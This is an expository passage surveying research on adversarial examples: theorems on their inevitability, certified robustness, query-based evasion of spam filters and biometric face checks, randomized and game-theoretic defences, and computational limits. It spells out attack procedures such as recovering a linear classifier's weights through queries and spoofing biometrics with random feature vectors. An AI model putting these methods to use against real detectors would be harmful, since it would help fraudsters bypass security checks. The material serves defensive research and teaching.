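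The theorem applies to inputs made of n independent features with any distributions, if the budget limits how many features the attacker may change. With 10,000 features and an error rate of 1%, at least half of all inputs are within 231 feature changes of an error. The theorem shows only that these errors exist, but *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find them in polynomial time when the error rate is not negligible.

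The other two theorems and the transport bounds do not require the classifier to make any errors before the attack. They count any change in the classifier's answer as a success for the attacker, even if the altered input really belongs to the new class.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that images come from a generator, a smooth function that turns d independent standard normal numbers into an image. Smooth means that moving the d numbers by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, for some constant L. If no class contains more than half of the images, at least 83% of images lie within 2L of one that the classifier labels differently. If L = 1, d = 10,000 and a typical image has length √d = 100, this distance is 2% of the typical image's length.

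Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, drop the generator and assume instead that each class is spread out. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so the images fill a cube, and the probability density of a class is nowhere more than U times that of a uniform distribution. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. An image from this class is misclassified, or lies within ε of an image with another label, with probability at least

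1 − U × e^(−2πε²)/(2πε)

For a uniform class, U is 1, and a distance of 1 covers 99.97% of images, although opposite corners of a cube with 3,072 dimensions are about 55 apart. But U grows extremely fast as a class becomes less uniform. If each pixel uses only 80% of its range, U is at least about 10²⁹⁸, and the formula guarantees nothing even at a distance of 10.

For a spoof detector, this theorem also tends to cover wrongful rejection rather than wrongful acceptance. A face check accepts only a small part of all possible images, so "genuine" is the class that fills less than half of the cube. The theorem then shows that an attacker could get a customer's image rejected, but not that a mask would pass. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that a classifier could escape the bound by answering "don't know" to most inputs, though an attacker could still alter images to get that answer. This wouldn't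 help a spoofer, because a face check treats "don't know" as a rejection.

### Measurements on real images

The same papers raised the first doubts about applying the theorems to photographs. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a set containing 1% of the handwritten digits in MNIST that was as far as possible from the rest, and found one at an average distance of 6.59. A network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, yet the average distance to its nearest error was only 1.3. Fawzi and colleagues calculated that, for a quarter of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a change of at most 10% of the image's length would fool any classifier. Ordinary networks failed at changes of about 0.02%, which is about 500 times smaller than that bound, and a network trained on altered images failed at 0.2%, which is 50 times smaller.

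Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, measured the effect directly by searching for a set of images with as few others near it as possible. They covered the dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. On CIFAR-10, they let an attacker change each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a standard limit usually written as 8/255. One set held 5.94% of the test images, and only 18.13% were either in it or close enough for the attacker to move them into it. Attacks on the most robust network of the time succeeded on 52.96% of images.

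The comparison is slightly unfair because that network already misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images. With a set of about that size, the share within reach rose to 29%, still far below 53%. On MNIST the gap was much smaller, 8.3% against 10.7%, so the digit network seemed to be near its geometric limit.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) removed that impression with a better search, described in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, which considered only sets with a flat boundary. They first tried both methods on artificial, normally distributed data, for which the correct answer was 25.95%. The new method gave 26.4% and the old one 89.8%. On CIFAR-10, the new method found a set containing 5.2% of the images that grew to only 6.3% at the standard budget. On MNIST, a set containing 1.25% grew to 1.75% at the budget where the older method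 had found 7.2%. Concentration therefore does not rule out a CIFAR-10 classifier that makes errors on 5% of images and still withstands attack on more than 93%. The search does not show how to train such a classifier, or that training one is possible.

The theorems' conclusions don't carry over to images, largely because images vary much more in some directions than in others. For normal data with unequal spread, an attacker has to move inputs farthest when the errors lie at the far end of the direction with the largest standard deviation σ, and the distance of 2.33 becomes 2.33σ. If one direction, such as overall brightness, accounts for a tenth of the total variance of 3,072, σ is 17.5, and half of the inputs can be at least 41 from any error. That is 74% of the typical length, compared with 4% when all directions vary equally.

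The location of the errors can therefore matter more than their number. Gilmer and colleagues also built a set in MNIST along a direction in which the digits hardly vary. It held only 0.01% of the probability, but its average distance from an image was 0.084, about one eightieth of the distance to the 1% set. A defender who only reduces the error rate may leave the most harmful errors in place.

The number of dimensions is also an unreliable guide to how easily an attacker can spoof a classifier. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of dimensions, but they proved that it only doubles the change needed to fool every classifier. Each image's length as a vector also doubles, so relative to that length, the enlarged digits are exactly as hard to defend as the originals. The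 56 × 56 digits have 3,136 dimensions, about as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph, yet classifiers for the photographs were far easier to fool. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater variety of the photographs.

### Data packed into a small volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They scale all inputs to a length of at most 1. Suppose a classifier's error rate is at most δ when an attacker may move each input by up to ε. They proved that at least one class then has a share of at least 1 − δ of its probability in a region whose volume is at most

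C × e^(−nε)

where C is the volume of all inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, this region is smaller than C by a factor of about 10¹³³.

In many dimensions, nearly all of a shape's volume lies close to its surface. An input is safe from the attacker only if it is more than ε from the edge of the region the classifier assigns to its class. Removing a layer of thickness ε from that region leaves only a tiny volume, and most of the class has to fit inside it for most of its inputs to be safe.

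Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the classes occupy regions with enough space between them. Packing alone does not guarantee this, because two classes may occupy the same small region. In Pal and colleagues' example, the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1. One class lies within 0.1 of a pole and becomes denser towards it, while the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The classifier's boundary is 0.1 from the pole.

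In many dimensions, this classifier is almost impossible to spoof if the class near the pole is "genuine". Nearly all inputs of the other class lie near the equator, about 1.5 from the region the classifier accepts. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 could push about a tenth of genuine inputs out of that region but could move almost no spoofs into it. The bound by Shafahi and colleagues does not apply here, because the density at the pole is infinite. A defender should therefore look for measurements that confine genuine inputs to a small region, far from any input the attacker can start with, and reject everything outside that region.

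These papers use the word "concentrated" in two senses, with opposite implications for the defender. In the inevitability theorems, a distribution is concentrated if almost every input lies near any set that is not tiny, which is bad for the defender. The uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere is a standard example. Pal and colleagues call a distribution concentrated if most of its probability lies in a tiny volume, a condition that a robust classifier requires. The uniform distribution is not concentrated by that definition. Shafahi and colleagues use this second sense when they write that concentrated datasets may be relatively safe.

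### How robust classifiers are now

Researchers measure robust accuracy either by attacking a classifier, which may overstate its robustness, or by proving that no attack within the budget can succeed. Such a proof, called a certificate, guarantees a minimum robust accuracy.

One kind of certificate comes from limiting how fast a classifier's scores can change. Suppose the lead of the top class over every other class can shrink by at most L per unit of distance. If the lead is m, no change smaller than m/L can alter the decision. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks built on this principle, explains that ordinary networks do not provide useful certificates because multiplying the limits of the separate layers usually gives a far larger L than necessary, and so a very small guaranteed distance.

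Another method, randomized smoothing, adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and takes a majority vote. If the winning class has probability p under the noise, no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the guaranteed distance is 1.16. Φ⁻¹ also appears in the limit on the defender in the Gaussian example, and neither formula includes the number of dimensions.

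These two methods currently give the best certificates against changes measured by straight-line distance, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the highest certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 among networks of the first kind. They also trained networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and improved certified accuracy there by up to 8%.

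Accuracy measured under attack is higher, but still well below ordinary accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten networks from a public CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the most robust of which classified 70.69% of images correctly under attack at the standard budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, reports 27% to 64% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with half the budget, it reports 26% to 64%, while an ordinary network classifies 93.58% of unaltered images correctly. In all these figures, a change to any wrong class counts as a success for the attacker, so a spoofer who needs one particular class has a harder task.

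The network that Mahloujifar and colleagues used for comparison in 2019 had a robust accuracy of about 47% on CIFAR-10. Later networks reached about 71% with the same maximum perturbation, so geometry cannot have made all of the earlier errors unavoidable. Prescott and colleagues measured a limit above 93%, so robust accuracy could still improve.

Pal and colleagues cite human vision as further evidence. People sometimes misread a badly written digit, but small changes to an image rarely mislead them. If this is right, a classifier can make errors on images with thousands of dimensions and still be robust, and networks are less robust than people because of how networks learn. However, the comparison favors people, because an attacker can calculate how each small change to an image affects a network's scores and use this to search for errors, but nobody can do that for a human brain.

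## How much the attacker must know about the classifier

To calculate how each change to an image affects a network's scores, an attacker must know the network completely. Most attackers know less, but they can often learn more by querying the classifier. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) therefore place black-box and white-box attackers at the two ends of one scale, the number of queries allowed. The scale runs from no queries, where the attacker can only guess, to unlimited queries, which let them learn every decision the classifier makes. The number an attacker needs depends mostly on the shape of the classifier's boundary and on how the attacker measures the size of a change.

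### Random inputs

An attacker who knows nothing about the classifier or the customer can still submit random inputs. If these are drawn uniformly from the input space, each one succeeds with a probability equal to the fraction of that space the classifier accepts. This fraction can be very different from the false acceptance rate, which engineers measure with other people's data and often use to judge the risk of a lucky guess.

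*On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) gives the example of a system that measures one feature between 0 and 1. All of the customer's samples fall below 0.5 and everyone else's fall above it. A threshold at 0.5 makes no errors on people, but it accepts half of all random numbers.

An attacker can still succeed by guessing when there are many features, even though a person's samples then fill a tiny part of the space. In a face system with 512 features, the average customer's samples spanned about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸ of the space. A classifier that accepted only inputs in this region would be safe from guessing. But training penalizes only errors on the training examples, and almost all of the space contains no examples, so a learning algorithm can assign the empty parts to either class without penalty.

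Zhao and colleagues rebuilt 16 systems, combining four kinds of biometric data (face, voice, gait and touchscreen swipes) with four kinds of classifier. They set each threshold so that false acceptances and false rejections were about equally common, and submitted a million random feature vectors to each customer's classifier. In nine of the 16 systems, random vectors succeeded more often than other people's data. The worst system had an error rate of 3% and accepted 78% of random vectors.

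The attacker needs to know only how many features there are and what range each can take. They also need a way to send feature vectors directly to the classifier, for example through a badly configured server, because they can't present a random list of numbers to a camera. Random raw inputs, which the system first converts into features, worked less well, but in some cases they were still accepted more often than the system's error rate. One system with an error rate of 5% accepted 12% of them.

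Customers differ widely from the averages, and concentration of measure may explain why for linear classifiers. Along any one direction that involves many features, random vectors have a standard deviation of only 0.29. If the classifier's boundary is 0.7 from the center of the space, more than 99% of random vectors get the same decision as the center. The center may be accepted for one customer and rejected for another, regardless of their false acceptance rates.

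The remedy is to train the classifier on examples from the empty space too. Zhao and colleagues generated random noise around each customer's samples and labeled it "not the customer" in training. This hardly changed the ordinary error rates, and it brought the acceptance of random vectors below the false acceptance rate in 15 of the 16 systems. An attacker who draws inputs from another distribution might still find gaps the noise did not cover, so a defender should test with several distributions.

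### High confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a defender cannot rely on low confidence to catch strange inputs when the classifier is a ReLU network, a very common type. A ReLU network is built from units that output the larger of zero and their input. The network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

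If almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. From then on, the gap between the highest class score and the others grows in proportion to the multiplier. The network converts scores into confidence with an exponential formula, so its confidence in the leading class approaches 100%. If there are two classes and the gap grows by 0.5 per unit, confidence is 99.3% at a multiplier of 10 and 99.995% at 20. The proof requires only the mild condition that no two classes have scores with the same slope in any region.

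The theorem applies only if inputs can be arbitrarily large. Pixels and normalized features have fixed ranges, so the theorem does not cover them directly. A defender who accepts feature vectors from outside should enforce such ranges. The theorem also does not determine which class a given direction leads to, so an attacker may have to try several directions before finding one that leads to "genuine".

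Other designs avoid high confidence far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes a score that fades with distance, so far from all examples every class gets about the same confidence. Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to give equal confidence to all classes on noise images, and on the most confidently classified image they could find near each one. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network. As an input moves far from the data, the extra class provably outweighs all the original ones, and a face check can treat that class as a rejection.

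### Locating a linear boundary with queries

An attacker who can query the classifier can do much better than guess. A spammer, for example, can open an account with a public mail service and send test messages to it. Lowd and Meek assume that the attacker can submit any list of feature values and sees only whether the classifier accepts it. The attacker has one input they want to use, which the classifier rejects, and another that it accepts. Changing feature i of the desired input by one unit costs aᵢ, and the total cost is the sum over all features. The attacker only needs to find a near-minimal input, meaning an accepted input whose cost is within a chosen factor of the lowest possible, for example within 1%.

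A linear classifier rejects an input if the weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. The attacker can find the weights as follows.

1. Change the features of the rejected input one at a time to their values in the accepted input. At some point the decision must flip, and the feature that flipped it has a weight other than zero.
2. Find the value at which that feature flips the decision by binary search. Try the midpoint of the interval, keep the half that contains the flip, and repeat. Ten queries narrow the interval by a factor of 1,024.
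3. Move that feature a fixed step away from the boundary. Then change each of the other features in turn until the decision flips back. A feature that needs half as large a change as another has twice its weight.
4. Divide each weight by the cost of changing that feature. Starting from the desired input, change only the feature with the highest ratio until the classifier accepts.

The attacker can minimize effort by changing a single feature because the score is a weighted sum. Suppose the weights are 3 and 1, the threshold is 13, and the spammer's message has feature values of 4 and 6, so its score of 18 must fall by 5. If changing the first feature by one unit takes 1 unit of effort and changing the second takes 0.2, the spammer needs 1.67 units of effort using only the first feature and 1 using only the second. Lowering the score with a mixture of the two takes an amount in between.

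With 100 features at ten-bit precision, the searches take about 1,000 queries, and the first step adds at most 100. Each extra bit of precision adds one query per feature. Keeping a linear classifier secret therefore helps the defender little unless there is a strict limit on queries.

An attacker cannot use binary search on features that are either present or absent, such as words. Lowd and Meek proved that with such features, even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete. But the attacker does not need to know this about every feature. Starting from an accepted message, they can repeatedly undo one of its differences from the desired message, or replace two differences with a single new one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. If all changes count equally, this provably ends after a polynomial number of queries with at most twice the minimum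 number of changes.

No such method exists for arbitrary classifiers. Suppose a filter accepts exactly two messages, and the spammer knows only one of them. The other is close to the message the spammer wants to send. The filter rejects everything else, and a rejection gives no hint of where the unknown message lies, so the spammer can only try possibilities one by one.

The assumption that the attacker already has an accepted input also fits some systems better than others. A spammer can start with any ordinary email. A thief trying to pass a bank's face check has usually succeeded once they find one accepted input, so these algorithms help only if the thief must then make that input look like something else.

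### Convex regions

Many detectors have curved boundaries. An anomaly detector, for instance, may accept everything within a certain distance of typical behavior. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers whose accepted or rejected region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The number of queries needed to learn the whole boundary of a general convex region grows exponentially with the number of features, D. But an attacker can often find a near-minimal spoof with far fewer queries, because they need only one good point.

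Suppose first that the rejected region is convex and that the cost is the weighted sum of the changes, as before. The inputs that cost at most C then form a diamond around the attacker's desired input. The diamond has 2D corners, because each of the D features can be changed up or down on its own. The attacker submits all the corners. If the classifier rejects them all, then by convexity it rejects everything in the diamond, so any spoof must cost more than C. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has a spoof that costs C. The attacker can then repeat the test with a better guess of the lowest cost.

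If the lowest cost is initially known only to within a factor of 1,000, ten rounds narrow it to within 1%. With 100 features, the attack takes at most 2,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a version whose worst case grows with the square root of the number of rounds L, and they prove that no method can always succeed with fewer than D queries.

The result changes completely if the attacker measures cost by straight-line distance. The inputs within a given distance form a ball, which has no corners. The classifier may accept a thin slice on any side of the ball, and each query checks only a small part of the surface. Nelson and colleagues proved that an attacker who wants to get within a factor 1 + ε of the lowest cost needs, in the worst case, at least

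[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

queries. With 100 features, this is about 1.3 million for a spoof within twice the lowest cost, and about 10³⁷ for one within 10%. An attacker who is content with ten times the lowest distance can still use the 200 corners, because the largest ball that fits inside the diamond is √D times smaller than the diamond.

If the accepted region is convex instead, testing corners is not enough, because the diamond may touch the region along a side. The attacker can take a random walk inside the accepted region to estimate its center, cut away the part farther from the desired input, and repeat.

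| Convex region | Cost is the sum of changes | Cost is straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected inputs | order of L + D√L queries | exponential in D |
| Accepted inputs | order of D⁵ | order of D⁵ |

The last row leaves out logarithmic factors. Polynomial does not always mean practical, since D⁵ is already ten billion for 100 features. The exponential bound is also of limited use to a defender because it holds for the worst convex region. A linear classifier's rejected region is convex too, yet the classifier is easy to evade under either cost because the attacker can learn all its weights. In practice, attackers may be hindered more by having to submit actual emails or files, since, as Nelson and colleagues point out, it can be hard to construct one with chosen feature values.

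### Scores reveal more than decisions

If a system returns a score as well as a decision, an attacker can make a small change to the input, keep it if the score improves, and try another. With D + 1 queries, they can also estimate how the score responds to each of the D features and change all of them at once. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that a biometric system should output only "accept" or "reject".

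Score-based attacks are generally stronger than attacks that use only the classifier's decisions, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). The paper assumes the attacker has a fixed query budget, so its defence only has to raise the number of queries the search needs to converge, rather than make the attack impossible.

Information theory gives a minimum for that number. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) proves that the number of queries an attacker needs grows in inverse proportion to the information each answer reveals, even if the attacker chooses each query in the light of all earlier answers. Suppose that the attacker must identify which of K equally likely classifiers the defender is using, with a probability of error of at most ε, and that each answer reveals at most I bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result, then gives

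number of queries ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

With 2¹⁰⁰ possible classifiers and an error of 10%, the attacker needs at least 89 queries if each answer is a plain decision, which reveals at most one bit. A score with 1,024 levels can reveal ten bits, so the minimum falls to nine queries. If 99% of the answers are "reject" whatever the classifier, each answer reveals at most about 0.08 bits on average, and the minimum rises to about 1,100. Binary search is efficient because each query is about equally likely to return either decision.

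### Classifiers that the defender can learn

The results so far concern particular shapes, but Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved a more general one in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*. A class of classifiers is efficiently learnable if, for any distribution of inputs, an algorithm can come close to the best classifier in the class with a polynomial number of examples and steps. If the defender chooses a classifier from such a class, an attacker who sees its decisions on similar inputs can efficiently learn a copy that agrees with it on all but a share ε of such inputs, for any ε above zero.

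In the one-step proof, the attacker runs the defender's own learning algorithm, but uses the defender's decisions as the labels. The defender's classifier is in the class and fits these labels perfectly. The algorithm is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest error in the class, which is now zero.

Vorobeychik and Li tested this on a collection of emails with two common spam filters, naive Bayes and a support vector machine. As predicted, the attacker's copies became more accurate with more data. The effect was much stronger for the support vector machine, the better learner of the two, because an algorithm that learns well from the defender's data also learns well from the defender's decisions.

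However, an accurate copy of the classifier is not always enough to produce a spoof. If a password check accepts only one string of 128 bits, a rule that rejects every string agrees with it on all but one of the 2¹²⁸ possible strings. An attacker who learns from random strings will settle on that rule, which is almost perfectly accurate but doesn't help find the password. In the theorem, accuracy means agreement on typical inputs, but a spoof may be an unusual input on which the copy and the original differ.

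An attacker can often fool a neural network by finding adversarial examples for a copy of it. In a 2017 attack described by Głuch and Urbanke, Papernot and colleagues trained a new network on the target network's answers, then looked for adversarial examples for the copy. Many of these also fooled the target. The attacker makes all the queries in such an attack before the spoofing starts, so a defender who watches for suspicious activity has to notice the queries themselves.

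### Lower bounds from the variety of possible boundaries

A proof that an attacker needs many queries must specify what the attacker does not know. Głuch and Urbanke assume an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the task, the distribution of inputs and the learning algorithm. The attacker lacks only the training data and any random choices the algorithm made. They define query complexity as the smallest number of queries that lets such an attacker, with a probability of at least 99%, cause at least half as many errors as a white-box attacker could with the same distortion budget.

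Their lower bound follows from counting. After the queries, the attacker commits to a plan that fixes how to alter every possible input. With q yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^q possible records of the answers, so the attacker can arrive at no more than 2^q plans. Suppose that any single plan succeeds against at most a share s of the classifiers that training might have produced. All the plans together then cover at most a share 2^q × s, and this must be at least the required probability of success. Therefore

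q ≥ log₂(0.99 / s)

If no single plan works against more than one in a million of the possible classifiers, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. For this argument to guarantee 1,000 queries, that share would have to be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The defender therefore benefits from a learning algorithm whose decision boundary varies greatly with the training data, which Głuch and Urbanke describe as having high entropy.

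Nearest-neighbor classification is such an algorithm, since it gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke proved, in a test case where the two classes lie on parallel lines, that an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples to come close to full white-box success. The boundary near one example depends only on its neighbors, so queries in one place give no information about distant places. Głuch and Urbanke also studied the task of telling two concentric spheres apart, introduced by Gilmer and colleagues, and obtained a bound of order d for networks with quadratic units, where d is the number of dimensions. They suspect that linear classifiers and ordinary neural networks are much weaker against attackers with few queries, because their decisions in different places are closely related.

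A defender can rely on these bounds only against attackers who want many successes. A spammer who has to get many different messages past the filter must know much of the boundary. But a thief who needs only one accepted input can concentrate all queries in one place, and a few queries may be enough against a nearest-neighbor classifier.

The counting bound can also be far below the number of queries an attacker needs. Identifying the best of 100 features takes only about seven bits, but Nelson and colleagues showed that evading a convex detector with 100 features can take at least 100 queries, because most of the answers are predictable and so carry little information. A high lower bound is therefore useful to the defender, but a low one doesn't mean that a few queries are enough for the attacker.

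Attacks that use few queries can help the defender. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) consider an attacker who finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. They prove that if such an attacker needs only a polynomial number of queries, a defender can learn a robust classifier from a moderate number of examples, for certain classes of classifiers. Roughly, the attacker's queries form a short list of tests that show whether a classifier is robust at a given input, and a learner can use the same tests. The paper also identifies simple classes for which no finite number of queries can establish how robust a classifier is.

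### Randomized classifiers

A defender can keep an attacker uncertain by choosing at random between several classifiers for each input. Vorobeychik and Li analyze the case of two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of typical inputs. If the defender uses the first with probability p, the best single model the attacker can learn disagrees with the defender's decisions at a rate of

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

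This error is greatest at p = ½, where it equals Δ/2. The attacker cannot remove it by collecting more data, as they could with a fixed classifier.

The benefit depends on what the attacker does next. In a targeted attack, the attacker makes one input that evades one of the classifiers. If the defender happens to use that classifier, the attack succeeds. If the defender uses the other, Vorobeychik and Li assume that it succeeds with probability 1 − Δ. An attacker who targets the first classifier therefore succeeds with probability 1 − Δ + pΔ, and one who targets the second succeeds with probability 1 − pΔ. The attacker picks the larger, and the defender can do no better than to make the two equal with p = ½. The attack then succeeds with probability

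1 − Δ/2

The defender's best choice is an even split, even if one classifier is much more accurate than the other.

Randomizing between accurate classifiers gives the defender only a small gain. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, and an input that evades only one of them gets through half the time, so the attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time. If the attacker can retry and the defender draws again for every attempt, the overall success rate after ten attempts is about 99.99%. In Vorobeychik and Li's experiments, randomizing between two filters that used different features made copying harder, but the advantage faded as the filters had more training data and agreed more often.

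Less accurate classifiers would disagree more, so under this model they would withstand targeted attacks better. Vorobeychik and Li take this result as a sign of how much the model leaves out, not as a reason to use bad classifiers. The model uses the classifiers' disagreement on ordinary inputs to estimate how often a spoof of one fools the other, but the true rate could be higher or lower. An attacker who finds an input that both classifiers accept defeats the randomization completely.

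Against indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of inputs instead of one chosen target, the defender should usually always use the more accurate classifier. In most of the cases that Vorobeychik and Li study, the best probability p of using the less accurate classifier jumps from 0 to ½ as conditions change. This is because the defender's payoff is linear in p on each side of ½, so the best choice is at 0, ½ or 1.

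Randomness also makes each answer to a query less informative. If the defender flips decisions near the boundary with probability 10%, an answer there provides at most 0.53 bits instead of one, so the information-theoretic minimum number of queries nearly doubles. The flips also affect genuine inputs near the boundary. An attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer, so a modest amount of noise delays the attack but does not stop it.

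### When evasion makes the attack less effective

In these models the attacker loses nothing by evading the classifier, but a disguised attack often achieves less than an open one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) studies a game in which each attack v earns the attacker a reward R(v), and the attacker loses a fixed amount c if detected. The defender gains c from each detection but incurs a penalty for each false alarm. Both players know these amounts, the share of users who are attackers, and how often normal users produce each behavior v.

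If the defender used one fixed rule, the attacker would choose the most rewarding behavior that the rule accepts. At equilibrium, the defender instead picks a random threshold and flags any behavior whose reward to an attacker exceeds it, regardless of how unusual the behavior looks. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by considering only rules of this kind.

The defender sets the detection probabilities so that the attacker is indifferent between attacks. If one attack earns 5 more than another, the probability of detecting it must be higher by 5/c, where c is the attacker's loss when detected, so that the extra risk cancels the extra reward. The attacker in turn has to make the defender indifferent between flagging and accepting. Among the attacks that the defender sometimes flags and sometimes accepts, the attacker chooses each in proportion to how often normal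 users do the same thing. The attacker thus imitates only the part of normal users' behavior that would be most profitable for an attack.

In one of their examples, a user can access a target up to 100 times, and a normal user's number of accesses follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 20. One user in five is an attacker. An attacker gains 1 per access and loses 120 if detected, while the defender loses 140 for a false alarm. According to the formulas, the attacker accesses the target at least 23 times, and between 25 and 26 times on average. The probability of detection is zero at 23 accesses and rises by 1/120 with each additional access, so every choice from 23 to 100 gives the attacker the same expected payoff of 23.

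The classifier reduces what an attacker can gain from 100 accesses to 23, because a more aggressive attack isn't worth the risk. It does this even though it catches only about 2% of attackers, which would look like failure in an ordinary test. It flags fewer than one normal user in 200. A fixed threshold that held the attacker to 23 accesses would have to flag everyone with 24 or more, about 19% of normal users.

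With this defence, the defender does not need to hide the rule. Dritsoula and colleagues show that the equilibrium strategy guarantees the defender at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the attacker does. The attacker may therefore know all the probabilities, as long as the draw for the current user stays secret.

In the model, attackers keep their reward even if the defender detects them. This assumption fits a malicious phone app that earns money until the store removes it, or a false news story that spreads before anyone flags it. It does not fit a spam filter that blocks a message before anyone reads it, or a bank's face check, where a rejected mask earns the thief nothing. The thief also has little reason to fear detection unless the bank penalizes failed attempts, for example by locking the account or calling the customer.

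## Attackers and defenders with limited computing power

Query counts don't include the computation an attacker does between queries. Głuch and Urbanke assume that their attacker has unlimited computing time, and most of the earlier theorems assume the same of the defender. In practice both have limited time, so there may be spoofs that no attacker can find and robust classifiers that no defender can learn in the time available.

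Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time on an input of length n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A one-way function is efficient to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it on more than a negligible share of inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because no publicly known algorithm lets an ordinary computer efficiently recover the primes from their product.

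Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Protection of this kind always rests on some unproved assumption, because a white-box attacker can easily recognize a spoof by running the classifier on the altered input and measuring its distance from the original. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check in this way, and P is the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. If P equals NP, which is an open question, an attacker could efficiently find a spoof whenever one exists.

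### Robust classifiers that are infeasible to learn

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are easy to fool: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too many examples, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet.

They argue against the second reason. Suppose the defender has a list of N candidate classifiers, one of which has an error of at most 1% under attack. The defender can test every candidate on altered training examples and keep the one with the fewest errors. The defender needs on the order of 200 × ln N examples to get an error of at most 2% under attack. For N = 2¹⁰⁰, this is about 14,000, up to a constant factor. Collecting 14,000 examples is easy, but testing 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) candidates is not feasible.

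Bubeck and colleagues built a task to show that limited computing power can be the obstacle to robust classification. The inputs have many dimensions, and in most directions both classes follow the same normal distribution. In a few secret directions the classes are far apart, but their means, variances and many higher moments match those of the normal distribution, so simple averages do not reveal which directions these are. One more coordinate also reveals the class. A learner easily finds that coordinate and classifies unaltered inputs correctly, but an attacker can erase the information in it with a tiny change.

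They proved that robust learning takes exponentially many steps here for any algorithm that works through statistical queries. Such an algorithm chooses functions of the inputs and labels and receives the average of each, accurate to within a small tolerance, but has no access to individual examples. Most standard learning methods fit this description, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks. The proof needs no hardness assumption, but it does not cover other algorithms. That limit matters because, for the hidden-parity source, statistical queries also cannot find the hidden subset efficiently, while simple algebra on individual samples can.

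*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers all efficient algorithms by adding an assumption. In its task, one class consists of random strings and the other of strings from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string into a long one that looks random. Anyone who knows the two prime factors of a certain large number can tell the classes apart. If the quadratic residuosity assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can do so without the factors. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell squares from certain non-squares modulo that number without knowing its factors.

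*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) points out a weakness in that task. The factors help only with unaltered strings, so the classifier has to undo the attacker's changes by trial and error. There are about 166 million ways to choose three changed bits in a 1,000-bit string, but about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten, so the robust classifier is efficient only when the attacker changes very few bits.

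They built a better task from a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to turn each string x into a bit F(x). Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell these bits from coin tosses. Cryptographers can build such a function from any one-way function.

1. Draw a random string x and compute F(x) with the key.
2. For class 0, write down x followed by F(x). For class 1, write down x followed by the opposite bit.
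3. Encode the result with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy for a decoder to restore the original after some of the bits have changed.
4. Put the class, 0 or 1, in front.

A learner can reach perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs by reading the first bit, which an attacker can flip. A classifier that has the key ignores this bit, decodes the rest and checks the result against F(x), so it withstands changes to one eighth of all bits. To be robust, a learner without the key would have to predict F(x) for a new x, which no efficient learner can do better than by guessing. High accuracy in ordinary tests is therefore no evidence that a defender can feasibly learn a robust classifier, even if one exists.

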